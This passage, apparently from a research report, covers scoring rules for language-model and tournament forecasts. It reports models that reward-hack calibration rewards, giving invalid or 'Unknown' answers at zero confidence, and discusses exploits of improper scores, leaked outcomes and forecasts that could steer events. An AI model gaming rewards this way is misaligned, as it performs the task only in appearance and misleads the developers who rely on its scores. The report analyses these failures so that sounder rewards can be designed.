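The two sides are equal only if the density is flat across that cent, so a spike within it now lowers the score. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes adding noise as standard practice for image models.

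A third defence is to cap how sharp a forecast can be. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced that the most probability a bot could put in one bin would fall from 0.59 to 0.2. The stated reason was to give bots, which submit forecasts through software, the same limit as people using the website. It also says forecasters rarely need to put that much in one bin, but doesn't mention gaming.

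The lower cap reduces the best possible log score by ln(0.59/0.2), or about 1.1, but it doesn't stop a porcupine forecast whose spikes each hold less than 20%. It also penalizes some honest forecasts. A forecaster who is 90% sure of no change has to spread that 90% over at least five bins and loses 1.5 on the log score if nothing changes. Scoring bin probabilities seems better wherever the grader knows how the outcome will be rounded.

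The bot that won the tournament, GreeneiBot2, builds its numeric forecasts from "percentiles and spikes", according to its maker. Metaculus reports this description but doesn't attribute the win to any part of it. We can't tell from the description whether the spikes were honest.

### Ranges that cannot miss

If a grader checks only whether outcomes fall inside the stated ranges, a forecaster can say that gasoline will cost between zero and a million dollars and never miss. Requiring exactly 90% of outcomes to fall inside doesn't help much, because the forecaster can give ranges that are sure to contain the outcome on nine questions and one that is sure to miss on the tenth. *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?* (2013) calls this kind of check a crude measure that fails to use all the information. The exploit follows from the definition of coverage, but there seems to be no published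 case of a language model learning it from a coverage reward.

An improvised penalty for width creates a different problem by discouraging the forecaster from admitting uncertainty when it is greatest. Suppose the reward is one point for a hit minus one point per dollar of width. Widening the range then raises the expected reward only where the forecaster's probability density is above 1 per dollar. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the range with the highest expected reward contains 90% of outcomes, so the reward looks well chosen. At 20 cents, the best range contains only 76%. At 50 cents, the density is below 1 everywhere, so the best range has zero width.

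The interval score avoids both problems by charging for the distance of a miss as well as for width.

### Paying for correct answers as well as calibration

Many questions ask the model to name an answer and state its confidence in it. A developer then wants to reward both accuracy and calibration, and combining the two can backfire. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), whose reward is

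R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence. Higher is better. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model honestly states q = p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

If a log penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which falls and then rises as p increases.

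| Chance the answer is correct | Expected reward, Brier penalty | Expected reward, log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.003 | −0.15 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Under the log penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct earns more on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. The wrong answer earns no point for correctness, but it also incurs no penalty. If the model instead gives its best answer and reports its confidence honestly, the expected penalty is larger than the expected point.

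Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for removing the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. At any stated confidence q, the penalty for a correct answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most the bonus for correctness. For the Brier score, the difference between the two penalties is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a one-point bonus is enough. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which has no upper limit. Setting a minimum stated confidence of 0.1% limits it to about 6.9, so a 7-point bonus would then be enough.

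The exploit also appeared in an experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model received up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. After training with the log penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was nearly perfect. After training with the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and got 34.4% right.

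The exploit was unusually easy in this task because the instructions offered the wrong answer as an option and the model was nearly always uncertain. The log penalty did much less harm on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. There, the log-trained model answered 59.5% of questions correctly, against 62.1% for the Brier-trained model, and showed no sign of the exploit.

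Without a bonus for correctness, a model can also game the Brier score. The expected reward is then −p(1 − p), which is the same for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Applying the reward only to the text that discusses and states the confidence kept accuracy at 62.0%, but calibration was worse than under RLCR.

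*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tested similar rewards on forecasting questions generated from news, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Its label "only Brier score" can mislead, because it refers to the RLCR reward, which already includes a point for a correct answer. The paper's proposed reward adds a second point.

Rewarding accuracy alone produced such poor calibration that the model would have scored better by always stating zero confidence. The RLCR reward fixed the calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its samples. Adding a second point for correctness cut those answers to about 4% of samples and improved accuracy, while the Brier score stayed about the same.

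"Unknown" is never the best answer under the RLCR reward, but on hard questions it gives up very little expected reward. A guess with a 5% chance of being correct, reported at 5% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.0025, compared with 0 for "Unknown" at 0% confidence. Awarding a second point for a correct answer raises the guess's expected reward to 0.0525, which gives the model 21 times as much incentive to guess and learn which guesses work.

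A forecaster that picks its own range and states its confidence in it can gain reward by making the range very wide. For example, "Between zero and a million dollars, 100% confident" earns the full RLCR reward. Requiring a whole distribution for a fixed quantity prevents this, because the forecaster has no separate answer to choose. Developers who want ranges should fix the confidence level and use the interval score.

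Training can also improve average calibration without making confidence more informative, for example if a model always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR. The model's calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

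Informative confidence would earn the model more reward, so bunching its stated confidence on a few values isn't reward hacking. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers, and reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model tries. Wang and colleagues therefore first train the model on examples covering the full range of confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same bunching in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, and avoid it by computing confidence from the model's probabilities for two reserved tokens. Both papers describe a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that Damani and colleagues had dropped, so this step may explain part of the bunching.

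### Malformed answers and degenerate text

Mild penalties for invalid answers leave a loophole under any scoring rule. Metaculus' tournament has a small one because it rejects numeric forecasts that put little or no probability inside the question's range. The rule is meant to prevent extremely bad scores, but it also spares bots the penalty for their very worst forecasts. Some of Metaculus' own bots had forecasts rejected for this reason, apparently because their models were weak and not because anyone designed them to exploit the rule.

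In their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues saw model outputs that contained gibberish and switched between languages. This may not be reward hacking, since the Brier reward depends only on the final probability and doesn't penalize unreadable text in the rest of the response. They added an automatic check that deducted reward for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, and could add some for a good explanation, but some gibberish remained.

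A bonus for good explanations or a penalty for formatting errors doesn't change which probability is best, as long as it doesn't depend on the probability. But a model rewarded for explanations may learn to write whatever the checker scores highly. The formatting check in the 2025 experiments set the reward to zero after an error, which is a penalty only if valid answers earn more than zero. Under a plain negative Brier reward, zero is the highest possible score, so an answer with a formatting error would earn as much as a perfect forecast.

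### Leaked outcomes

If a forecaster can find out what happened, every proper scoring rule rewards it for using that knowledge. Developers train and test on past questions because waiting for new ones to resolve takes months, so leaked answers are a constant risk. Researchers have observed several kinds of leaks.

- The model may remember the outcome from its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore later events fails, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. Its defence is to split the model's reasoning into separate claims, check when each became known, and build the forecast only from claims that pass.
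- Search results may reveal it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows search engines returning revealing pages despite date limits. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021.
- The question may contain it. When *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* generated questions from news articles, more than 40% of those selected included the answer in their text, although the instructions prohibited this.
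- The choice of questions may hint at it. If a company shuts down, later news mentions it less, so a generator working from that news writes fewer questions about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends keeping only questions for which the grader could already have confirmed any of the possible answers. Questions that resolve early cause a similar bias.

Training on questions that leak their answers can make a model worse at real forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training on 30,000 questions improved performance when leaks were removed but reduced it when they were left in, perhaps because the model learned to look for the answer in the question. The researchers also replaced live search with a fixed news archive and used only articles published at least a month before the question resolved.

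Repeating questions in training has a similar effect, so in their 2025 experiments Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in date order. They tested only on forecasts made after every training question had resolved, and they had OpenAI's o3 flag news stories that revealed later information. The safest test is still to record forecasts before the outcome occurs, as live tournaments do.

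### Forecasts that change the outcome

The theory of proper scoring assumes that a forecast doesn't affect what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956. The assumption fails when people act on published forecasts, for example when a forecast that a bank will collapse scares its depositors into withdrawing their money.

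Suppose a bank's chance of collapse is 20% plus half of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. The only accurate forecast is 40%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. Publishing 0% lowers the chance of collapse to 20% and the expected loss to 0.20. The forecaster therefore gets a better expected score by publishing an inaccurate forecast, because doing so makes the outcome easier to predict. Under the log score, the forecast with the best expected score is about 18%, which makes the true chance 29%.

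*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is general. For yes/no questions, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, some scoring rules can bring the report with the highest expected score as close as desired to an accurate one. No scoring rule can guarantee this with more than two possible outcomes, so there is no general fix for forecasts of quantities and dates. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for yes/no questions and in a model that includes audits.

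These results are mathematical, and none is an observed case of a language model steering events to improve its score. Training on past questions can't directly reward such behaviour, because the outcomes are already fixed. The risk grows if developers keep training a model on live questions after people have started to act on its forecasts. Developers could remove most of the influence by keeping those forecasts private until the questions resolve, but then nobody could use them to make decisions.

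### Telling hacking from hedging and luck

A wide forecast is honest hedging when the forecaster really is uncertain, and a proper rule should reward it. "Unknown" can also be an honest answer when no guess has a realistic chance of being right. To tell hedging from hacking, a grader can rescore the same forecasts with a rule that the suspected exploit can't affect. A lead gained from density spikes disappears when the grader scores bin probabilities, and one gained from endless ranges disappears under the interval score. An honestly wide forecast keeps its advantage over an overconfident one after rescoring.

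A high score earned by luck tends not to last on new questions, even under the same scoring rule, while most exploits keep working. Leaks are an exception, because a forecaster that relied on leaked information also does worse on new questions and so can look merely lucky.

In the spring 2026 tournament, two bots had average scores high enough for the top five but answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus notes that they may have been lucky, which is partly why it ranks bots by total score. The top ten bots averaged between 13 and 19 points, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. If all 173 bots had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best about 6 points above the average. So the top ten were probably better than the typical bot, but their order could easily be due to chance.

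## What forecasting tournaments show

Forecasting tournaments test scoring rules on real questions, with entrants who want to win. But organizers usually use one rule for a whole season, and when they change it, the questions and entrants change too, so it is hard to isolate the rule's effect. Analysts can rescore old forecasts under another rule to see how much the ranking depends on the rule, but this doesn't show how entrants would have forecast if they had known that rule would be used.

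### Credit for near misses in a flu contest

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight since the 2013–14 season. Each week, teams forecast what share of outpatient visits would be for flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead. They also forecast when the season would start, when it would peak and how high the peak would be. They assigned probabilities to bins one week wide for timing and a tenth of a percentage point wide for illness levels.

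FluSight introduced a log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. The modified version, known as the multibin log score, also counts probability in bins near the outcome. In *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, the formula, written as a loss, is

−ln(pₖ₋₁ + pₖ + pₖ₊₁),

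where pₖ is the probability given to the bin that came true. For illness levels, the organizers later counted five bins on each side, so a forecast within half a percentage point was as good as an exact one. They wanted to measure accuracy that mattered in practice. The tolerance also made scores less sensitive to later corrections of the official figures.

The multibin log score is improper. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, gives the example of a forecaster who is sure the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks all three equally likely. The score counts the probability placed within one week of the actual peak. If the forecaster reports its true beliefs, all its probability counts when the peak comes in week 4, for a loss of zero, but only two-thirds counts when the peak comes in week 3 or 5, for a loss of 0.41. Its expected loss is 0.27. If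 it instead claims to be certain of week 4, its loss is zero in all three cases.

In general, the multibin score rewards forecasts that are too sharp because it is, apart from a constant, the ordinary log score of a blurred copy of the forecast. Each bin in the copy holds the average probability of the bins around it. The ordinary log score is proper, so the forecaster expects the best score when the blurred copy matches its beliefs, which requires submitting something sharper. For example, a forecaster might believe that next week's illness level follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With five bins counted on each side, the best normal distribution to submit has a standard deviation of about 0.39 points, and its 90% range would contain only 80% of outcomes.

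In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster believes that week 4 has a one-in-three chance of being the peak, and that weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 have a one-in-six chance each. The forecaster does best by reporting half the probability on week 3, half on week 5 and none on week 4, the most likely week. This lowers the expected loss from 0.64 to 0.46, because if the peak is in week 4, the forecast gets credit for the probability on both neighboring weeks.

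Bracher then applied the trick to real forecasts. He took the national forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016/17, and replaced each one with the version that would have the best expected multibin score if the original were correct. The average losses on the actual outcomes were:

| Target | Original forecasts | Retuned forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Illness level, 1 week ahead | 0.30 | 0.19 |
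| Illness level, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Illness level, 3 weeks ahead | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Illness level, 4 weeks ahead | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Week the season starts | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Peak week | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Peak height | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The retuned forecasts scored better on all seven targets without any new information about flu. If the original forecasts were too wide, sharpening them would also have improved their scores under a proper rule, which could explain part of the gain. But many of the retuned forecasts consisted of spikes with gaps between them, and an ordinary log score would penalize those heavily whenever the outcome fell in a gap.

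Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. He worries more about teams that tune their models to the contest's score and learn its distortion without noticing. A reinforcement learning program would learn the distortion more thoroughly. Teams could protect themselves by training on a different rule from the one used to grade them. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* follows this approach in part, using the ordinary log score to set the weights in its combined forecast because that score is proper and closely related to maximum likelihood.

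Nicholas Reich and other FluSight researchers replied to Bracher in a letter about which scores are most useful in public health. Its title, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, indicates their priority. The multibin score is easy to explain. An average loss of 0.30 means the team typically gave about 74% probability to values within half a point of the truth, which a health official can understand without knowing what a probability density is.

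Reich and Evan Ray, who also co-wrote the letter, later wrote a paper with Bracher in which they described the multibin score as more accessible to practitioners but listed its impropriety as a disadvantage. The score's interpretability seems to justify publishing it but not ranking teams by it. Bracher suggested ranking teams by a proper score and reporting measures that are easier to interpret alongside it. Contest organizers who want to give credit for near misses can also use the ranked probability score, which is proper.

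The CDC changed the rule starting with the 2019–20 season, and *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply to it. The new rule, described in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, scored only the probability given to the bin containing the outcome and capped the loss at 10. The cap makes the rule slightly improper, because a forecaster gains slightly by reporting zero for any bin it believes has less than about a 0.012% chance.

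### From bins to quantiles

When flu forecasts used fixed bins, they tended to get worse log scores in severe seasons, and the researchers who forecast flu for small areas rescaled their bins to correct for this. COVID-19 deaths would have been even harder to bin, so the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected quantiles instead and graded them with the weighted interval score.

Bracher and colleagues also preferred that score on its merits. They expected more outcomes far from a team's forecast than with seasonal flu, because COVID-19 deaths had much less history. Under a log score, those outcomes can dominate the average unless the organizers cap the loss at an arbitrary value.

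Two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed on some future day, illustrate the difference. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, while forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual number is 190, far above both means.

| Loss | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 9.37 | 9.69 |
| Weighted interval score | 103.9 | 87.8 |

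F gets the better log score because its thicker upper tail gives 190 slightly more probability. G gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under F and 128 under G, both far too few, though the shortfall is smaller under G.

The CDC also moved to interval scores, according to *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey of the field. FluSight's graders first used a local rule with a tolerance, then an almost purely local rule, then one that rewards forecasts for being close to the outcome. They moved to quantiles as much because of the format of the forecasts as because of any finding that one rule identified better forecasters.

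Hub rankings changed when Buchweitz and his co-authors rescored the forecasts with the log score, and also when Bosse and colleagues took logarithms of the counts before scoring. But the teams had prepared their forecasts for the weighted interval score on the natural scale. If the organizers had announced a log score, a team with narrow forecasts might have widened them, so rescoring may exaggerate how much a different rule would have changed the final ranking.

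Errors in forecasts of cumulative deaths build up over time, so the longest forecasts can dominate a team's average score. Bracher and colleagues recommend also looking at each forecast horizon separately.

### How Metaculus scores a number

Metaculus grades numeric and date questions with a log score based on the probability density a forecast gave the outcome, and higher is better on all its scales. It measures density relative to the question's range, so a flat forecast over the whole range has a density of about 1 everywhere. The Baseline score compares a forecast with that flat one and is roughly 50 times the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome. The Peer score compares the forecast's log score with other forecasters' log scores on the same question.

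Metaculus keeps these scores finite with two limits. It adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, so the density at the actual value is never below 0.01, even if the forecaster ruled that value out. It also caps the density at about 35, so the narrowest possible forecast covers about 3% of the range. (Its AI tournament states this limit as a cap on the probability in one bin.) Baseline scores on these questions therefore run from −230 to +183, and Peer scores from −408 to +408.

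Suppose the gasoline question had a range of $3 to $5. The bot's forecast would have a density of 4.7 at the actual price of $4.103 and a Baseline score of about +77. A forecast spread evenly between $4.11 and $4.17 would get −230, the worst possible score, even though its lower end is less than a cent above the actual price.

The floor matters most in the tails, where it caps the loss at 4.6 on the natural-log scale. A narrow normal forecast could otherwise lose 50 or more when the outcome is far away. But the floor also gives forecasters little reason to think about their tails, because a density of 0.0001 at the outcome scores only half a point better than a density of zero. They even gain slightly by trimming their tails, since Metaculus adds the 1% back, but trimming can't raise their expected score by more than half a point.

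When Metaculus overhauled its scores in 2023, it kept the log score instead of switching to Brier. It explained that the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and that forecasting consequential tail events is one of its main goals. This argument is stronger for yes/no questions, where forecasts can go down to 0.1%, than for numeric ones, where much of the probability in the tails comes from the uniform floor.

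Metaculus also considered a rule that, like the CRPS, uses the whole distribution. In a survey, many users found it counterintuitive that a local rule gives no credit for being close, but many also found the alternative unintuitive when a forecast had two peaks. The second complaint makes sense. If a forecaster thinks a court will award either nothing or $10 million, with equal probability, the CRPS is $2.5 million whether the award is nothing or $5 million, even though the forecaster had ruled out $5 million.

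Metaculus had hoped the survey would show a strong preference, but the answers were fairly split, so it kept the local rule, the log score, which was simpler and already in use. That was reasonable for a platform used by people, but it isn't evidence that the log score identifies better forecasters, and how intuitive a rule feels is irrelevant to training a language model.

### The same crowd under two rules

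Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways, and comparing them shows how the scoring rules treat overconfidence. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then "extremises" the result, making it more confident to correct for people's tendency to hedge.

Metaculus compared the two on its resolved questions about AI. It rescaled the range of each numeric question to a length of 1 before calculating the CRPS.

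| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numeric and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| 50%, or a flat distribution | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The more sophisticated method did better on yes/no questions and slightly worse on quantities and dates, where the difference in CRPS was 0.007. The analysis doesn't test whether that difference could be due to chance, but it shows that both methods beat the flat forecast by much more than chance could explain.

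Metaculus also concludes from these figures that its forecasters did better on continuous questions than on yes/no ones. But the two columns are hard to compare because many of the thresholds that go into the CRPS are easy to forecast, and an unnecessarily wide question range adds more of them.

The Community Prediction did better than the Metaculus Prediction on both the CRPS and the log score. Its log score on Metaculus' track record page was 0.969, against 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction. Higher is better for log scores on that page, but lower is better for Brier scores. A commenter under the post thought the CRPS and the log score ranked the forecasts differently because they read higher log scores as worse, and corrected the mistake after one of the analysts explained the scoring.

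The Community Prediction's lead was larger on the log score. A flat forecast scores about zero there, so the Metaculus Prediction achieved 13% less improvement over a flat forecast than the Community Prediction did. On the CRPS, it achieved 9% less. (Comparing the raw CRPS values gives 7%, but ratios of raw log scores depend on where zero happens to be, so improvement over a flat forecast is a fairer basis.)

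The Metaculus analyst's explanation was that the log score punishes overconfidence more harshly. The community was already overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and extremising made it more so. This explanation fits the mathematics, but the analyst arrived at it by looking at the worst cases and didn't test it separately. He also thought that local rules are more appealing in theory but probably add noise in practice.

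When a developer combines several model forecasts, a correction that improves probability forecasts may make distribution forecasts worse. The log score is more likely to reveal the damage.

### Bots against professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments that compare AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. It picks the ten bots with the best scores on questions that the professionals don't answer and combines those bots' forecasts. It then compares the result with the professionals' combined forecast on the questions that both teams answer. The head-to-head score is the bot team's log score minus the professionals', in Metaculus points, so a positive score means the bots did better.

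The table combines Metaculus' results for the second quarter of 2025 with Metaculus' results for spring 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Questions | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4), 93 questions | −1.3 (−4.9 to 2.4), 99 questions |
| Yes/no | −14.8, 55 questions | −2.5, 63 questions |
| Multiple choice | −32.9, 17 questions | −5.0, 9 questions |
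| Numeric | −23.2, 21 questions | +3.5, 21 questions |

On numeric questions, 50 points correspond to one unit of natural logarithm, so the bots' deficit of 23.2 points means that the professionals typically gave the outcome a probability density 59% higher than the bots did. The bots' lead of 3.5 points in 2026 means that their density was typically 7% higher than the professionals'.

Metaculus gives no confidence intervals for the numeric questions because there were so few and the scores didn't follow a normal distribution. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that numeric scores varied about as much as scores on all questions, which had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question in spring 2026. The margin of error on an average over 21 questions would then be about 8 points either way, so the bots could have been anywhere from 5 points worse than the professionals to 12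 points better. It would take about 110 questions to show that a lead of this size is real.

The bots' lead could even come from one question. It totals 73 points over 21 questions, and the bots would have gained that many on a single question if they had given the outcome 4.3 times the density that the professionals gave it.

The improvement since 2025 is better supported. By the same method, the 2025 deficit has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the change of 27 points between the two seasons is 2.7 times its standard error. This change is also consistent with the improvement on the other question types. But the bots, their underlying models and the questions all changed between the seasons, so the change is not evidence about the scoring rule.

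In the latest season, the gap over all question types was even smaller. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a head-to-head score of −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935, so the professionals' lead is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The change from spring isn't statistically significant either. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

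Part of the bots' strength comes from combining them. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. For numeric questions, Metaculus averages the team members' distributions, which makes the combined forecast wider when the members disagree. The extra width protects a team from the large penalty that the log score gives a confident miss, and would compensate for individual bots whose distributions are too narrow. But adding weaker bots eventually hurts the team's score. A team of all 274 bots in summer 2026 scored −12.1.

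The result may also depend on the scoring rule, because rules differ in how much a large margin counts. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The tournament reports rely mainly on log-based scores. Rescoring the 21 numeric forecasts with the CRPS would show whether the bots led because their forecasts were closer to the outcomes or because a few of them put very high probability density on the outcomes.

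### Prizes can reward exaggeration

A proper rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score. But if only the top score wins a prize, finishing second is no better than finishing last, so a forecaster who wants the prize has a reason to take risks that lower its expected score while raising its chance of finishing first.

Suppose 100 forecasters enter a contest of 20 numeric questions, and all of them know the true distribution for each question, which is normal. If all report it honestly, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one of them instead makes all its forecasts 10% too narrow, its expected log loss rises by 0.012 per question. But it wins whenever the outcomes land a little closer to the center than usual, which happens about 41% of the time over 20 questions. Stating half the true width raises the expected loss by 0.81 per question, yet still gives that forecaster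 a 2% chance of winning, double its chance if it had reported honestly.

Real entrants disagree, so nobody could overtake the whole field with such a small change. The incentive to exaggerate remains, because winning against many rivals takes an unusually high score. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analyzed such contests in 2007 and found that competing forecasters do best by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe.

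Adding questions makes forecasters who exaggerate their confidence less likely to win, because luck matters less relative to the points they lose by exaggerating. With 297 questions, as in the spring 2026 bot tournament, the forecaster whose forecasts are 10% too narrow would come first about 10% of the time, and the one who uses half the true width would have practically no chance.

Jens Witkowski and co-authors proposed a different remedy. Their contest holds a lottery for one point on each question, and a forecaster's chance of getting the point rises with its proper score relative to the others' scores. The forecaster with the most points wins the prize. An honest forecast maximizes the chance of getting each point and therefore, if the questions are independent, the chance of winning the prize. However, the lotteries add more luck to the result.

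Metaculus instead divides the prize money among all forecasters whose Peer scores sum to a positive total, in proportion to the square of that total. In spring 2026, the winning bot's total was 3% higher than the runner-up's, so this formula would make its prize only 6% larger, whereas under winner-takes-all the runner-up would get nothing.

Squaring still rewards some risk, because

expected squared total = (expected total)² + variance of the total.

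The variance of the total score hardly matters for a strong forecaster. The winning bot scored about 5,440 points with a standard error of about 540, so the variance would make up only 1% of its expected squared total. For a bot with an expected total of 600 points and the same standard error, the variance would make up almost half, and the bot could gain by gambling. The squared expected total grows with the square of the number of questions, while the variance grows only in proportion to the number. That is why Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a large number of independent questions, though the description fits good forecasters better than mediocre ones.

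The scheme Metaculus used before March 2024 had a more serious problem. It made each forecaster's share of the prize pool proportional to the exponential of their total score, multiplied by the fraction of the time they had an active forecast. The exponential cancels the logarithm in the score, so on a single question, a forecaster with a small share of the pool earned money roughly in proportion to the probability they had given to the outcome. This is the improper rule from the die example. A forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would raise their expected payment by about a fifth by reporting 99%.

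Adding questions wouldn't have removed the incentive to exaggerate. The exponential of a sum is a product, and if the questions are independent, the expected product is largest when the forecaster exaggerates on each one. The size of the pool limited the effect, since no forecaster could win more than the whole pool.

Rankings create similar incentives without money. Metaculus awards medals by percentile rank. When it first tried ranking users by their average Peer score, the top users had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the top users had all answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus now fills in zeros for anyone with fewer than 40 scores, which lowers lucky averages. Ranking bots by total score serves the same purpose, although a bot that expects to do worse than its rivals on a question can still protect its total by skipping it.

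Developers who pick a model from a leaderboard have the same problem as tournament organizers. If they test many versions on a few questions and keep the one with the best score, they will tend to select versions that are overconfident and lucky, even when the scoring rule is proper. As in tournaments, the remedies are to use more questions and to consider the size of each lead as well as the ranking.

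## How language models score on numeric questions

A tournament bot may combine several models with search tools and hand-written code. Benchmarks give many models the same questions under fixed conditions, which makes it easier to see how a model handles uncertainty about a number. But many benchmarks collect only a probability or a single number, which limits what they reveal.

### 90% ranges on news questions

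The most direct test is *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026), which collected 90% ranges from 11 models on 1,000 questions generated from news articles, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered in three settings: with the question alone, with some background information, and with a tool for searching a fixed archive of about 320,000 news articles.

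No model reached 90% coverage in the main setting, which included the search tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%), GPT-5.4 (75.3%) and GPT-5.1 (74.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage at 61.5%. If the errors followed a normal distribution, Gemini's ranges would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 3 points, which is too small to explain the overconfidence but large enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

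Some of the questions barely required forecasting. One was about how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide by 2035, an amount they had settled in November 2024. The benchmark's filter was supposed to remove such questions. The ones it missed probably raised coverage, since a model that finds the answer can give a narrow range that still contains it.

Coverage ignores the width of a range, so the benchmark also computes the 90% interval score. It first takes logarithms of the range's endpoints and the outcome, so that questions about silver and about populations count equally. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 scored noticeably better than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage, and Claude Opus 4.6 also beat GPT-5.4, with a score of 7.00 and coverage of 73.6%. Sonnet 4.5 had a relatively poor score for its coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that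 GPT-5.1 is better at concentrating its ranges around plausible values, while Sonnet 4.5 gives wide ranges that still miss the outcome.

The scores alone don't prove either point, because misses affect them far more than the width of the ranges does. Missing by 12% adds as much to the score as multiplying the ratio of the range's top to its bottom by ten. A calibrated forecaster would average 7.32 only if the top of its typical range were about 340 times the bottom. The models' ranges are unlikely to be that wide on every question, so a few enormous misses probably account for much of the score. Answering in millions when the answer should be in single units can add about 276 points to a model's score on that question, and 25 such mistakes in 1,000 questions would add almost 7 to its average. The difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 could therefore come from a handful of questions. Median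 scores would help show whether it does.

The logarithm also rules out zero and negative values. The silver deficit, for example, could have turned out to be negative, meaning a surplus. If a model gives some chance that a storm will kill nobody, the bottom of its range should sometimes be zero, but that makes the range infinitely wide on a log scale. Qin and Andriushchenko don't say how they treated such cases. Anyone who used the score as a training reward, as they suggest, would have to decide how to handle them.

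### Large quantities, effort and the confidence requested

Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most covered fewer than 65%, and several covered less than half. On these large answers, the log interval score was above 10 for most models and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Unit errors may explain part of this, since large figures are often reported in thousands or millions.

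Sorting questions by their answers also exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the group with the largest answers contains more than its share of unexpectedly high outcomes. This is a mild version of the forecaster's dilemma, and sorting by the model's own median would avoid it.

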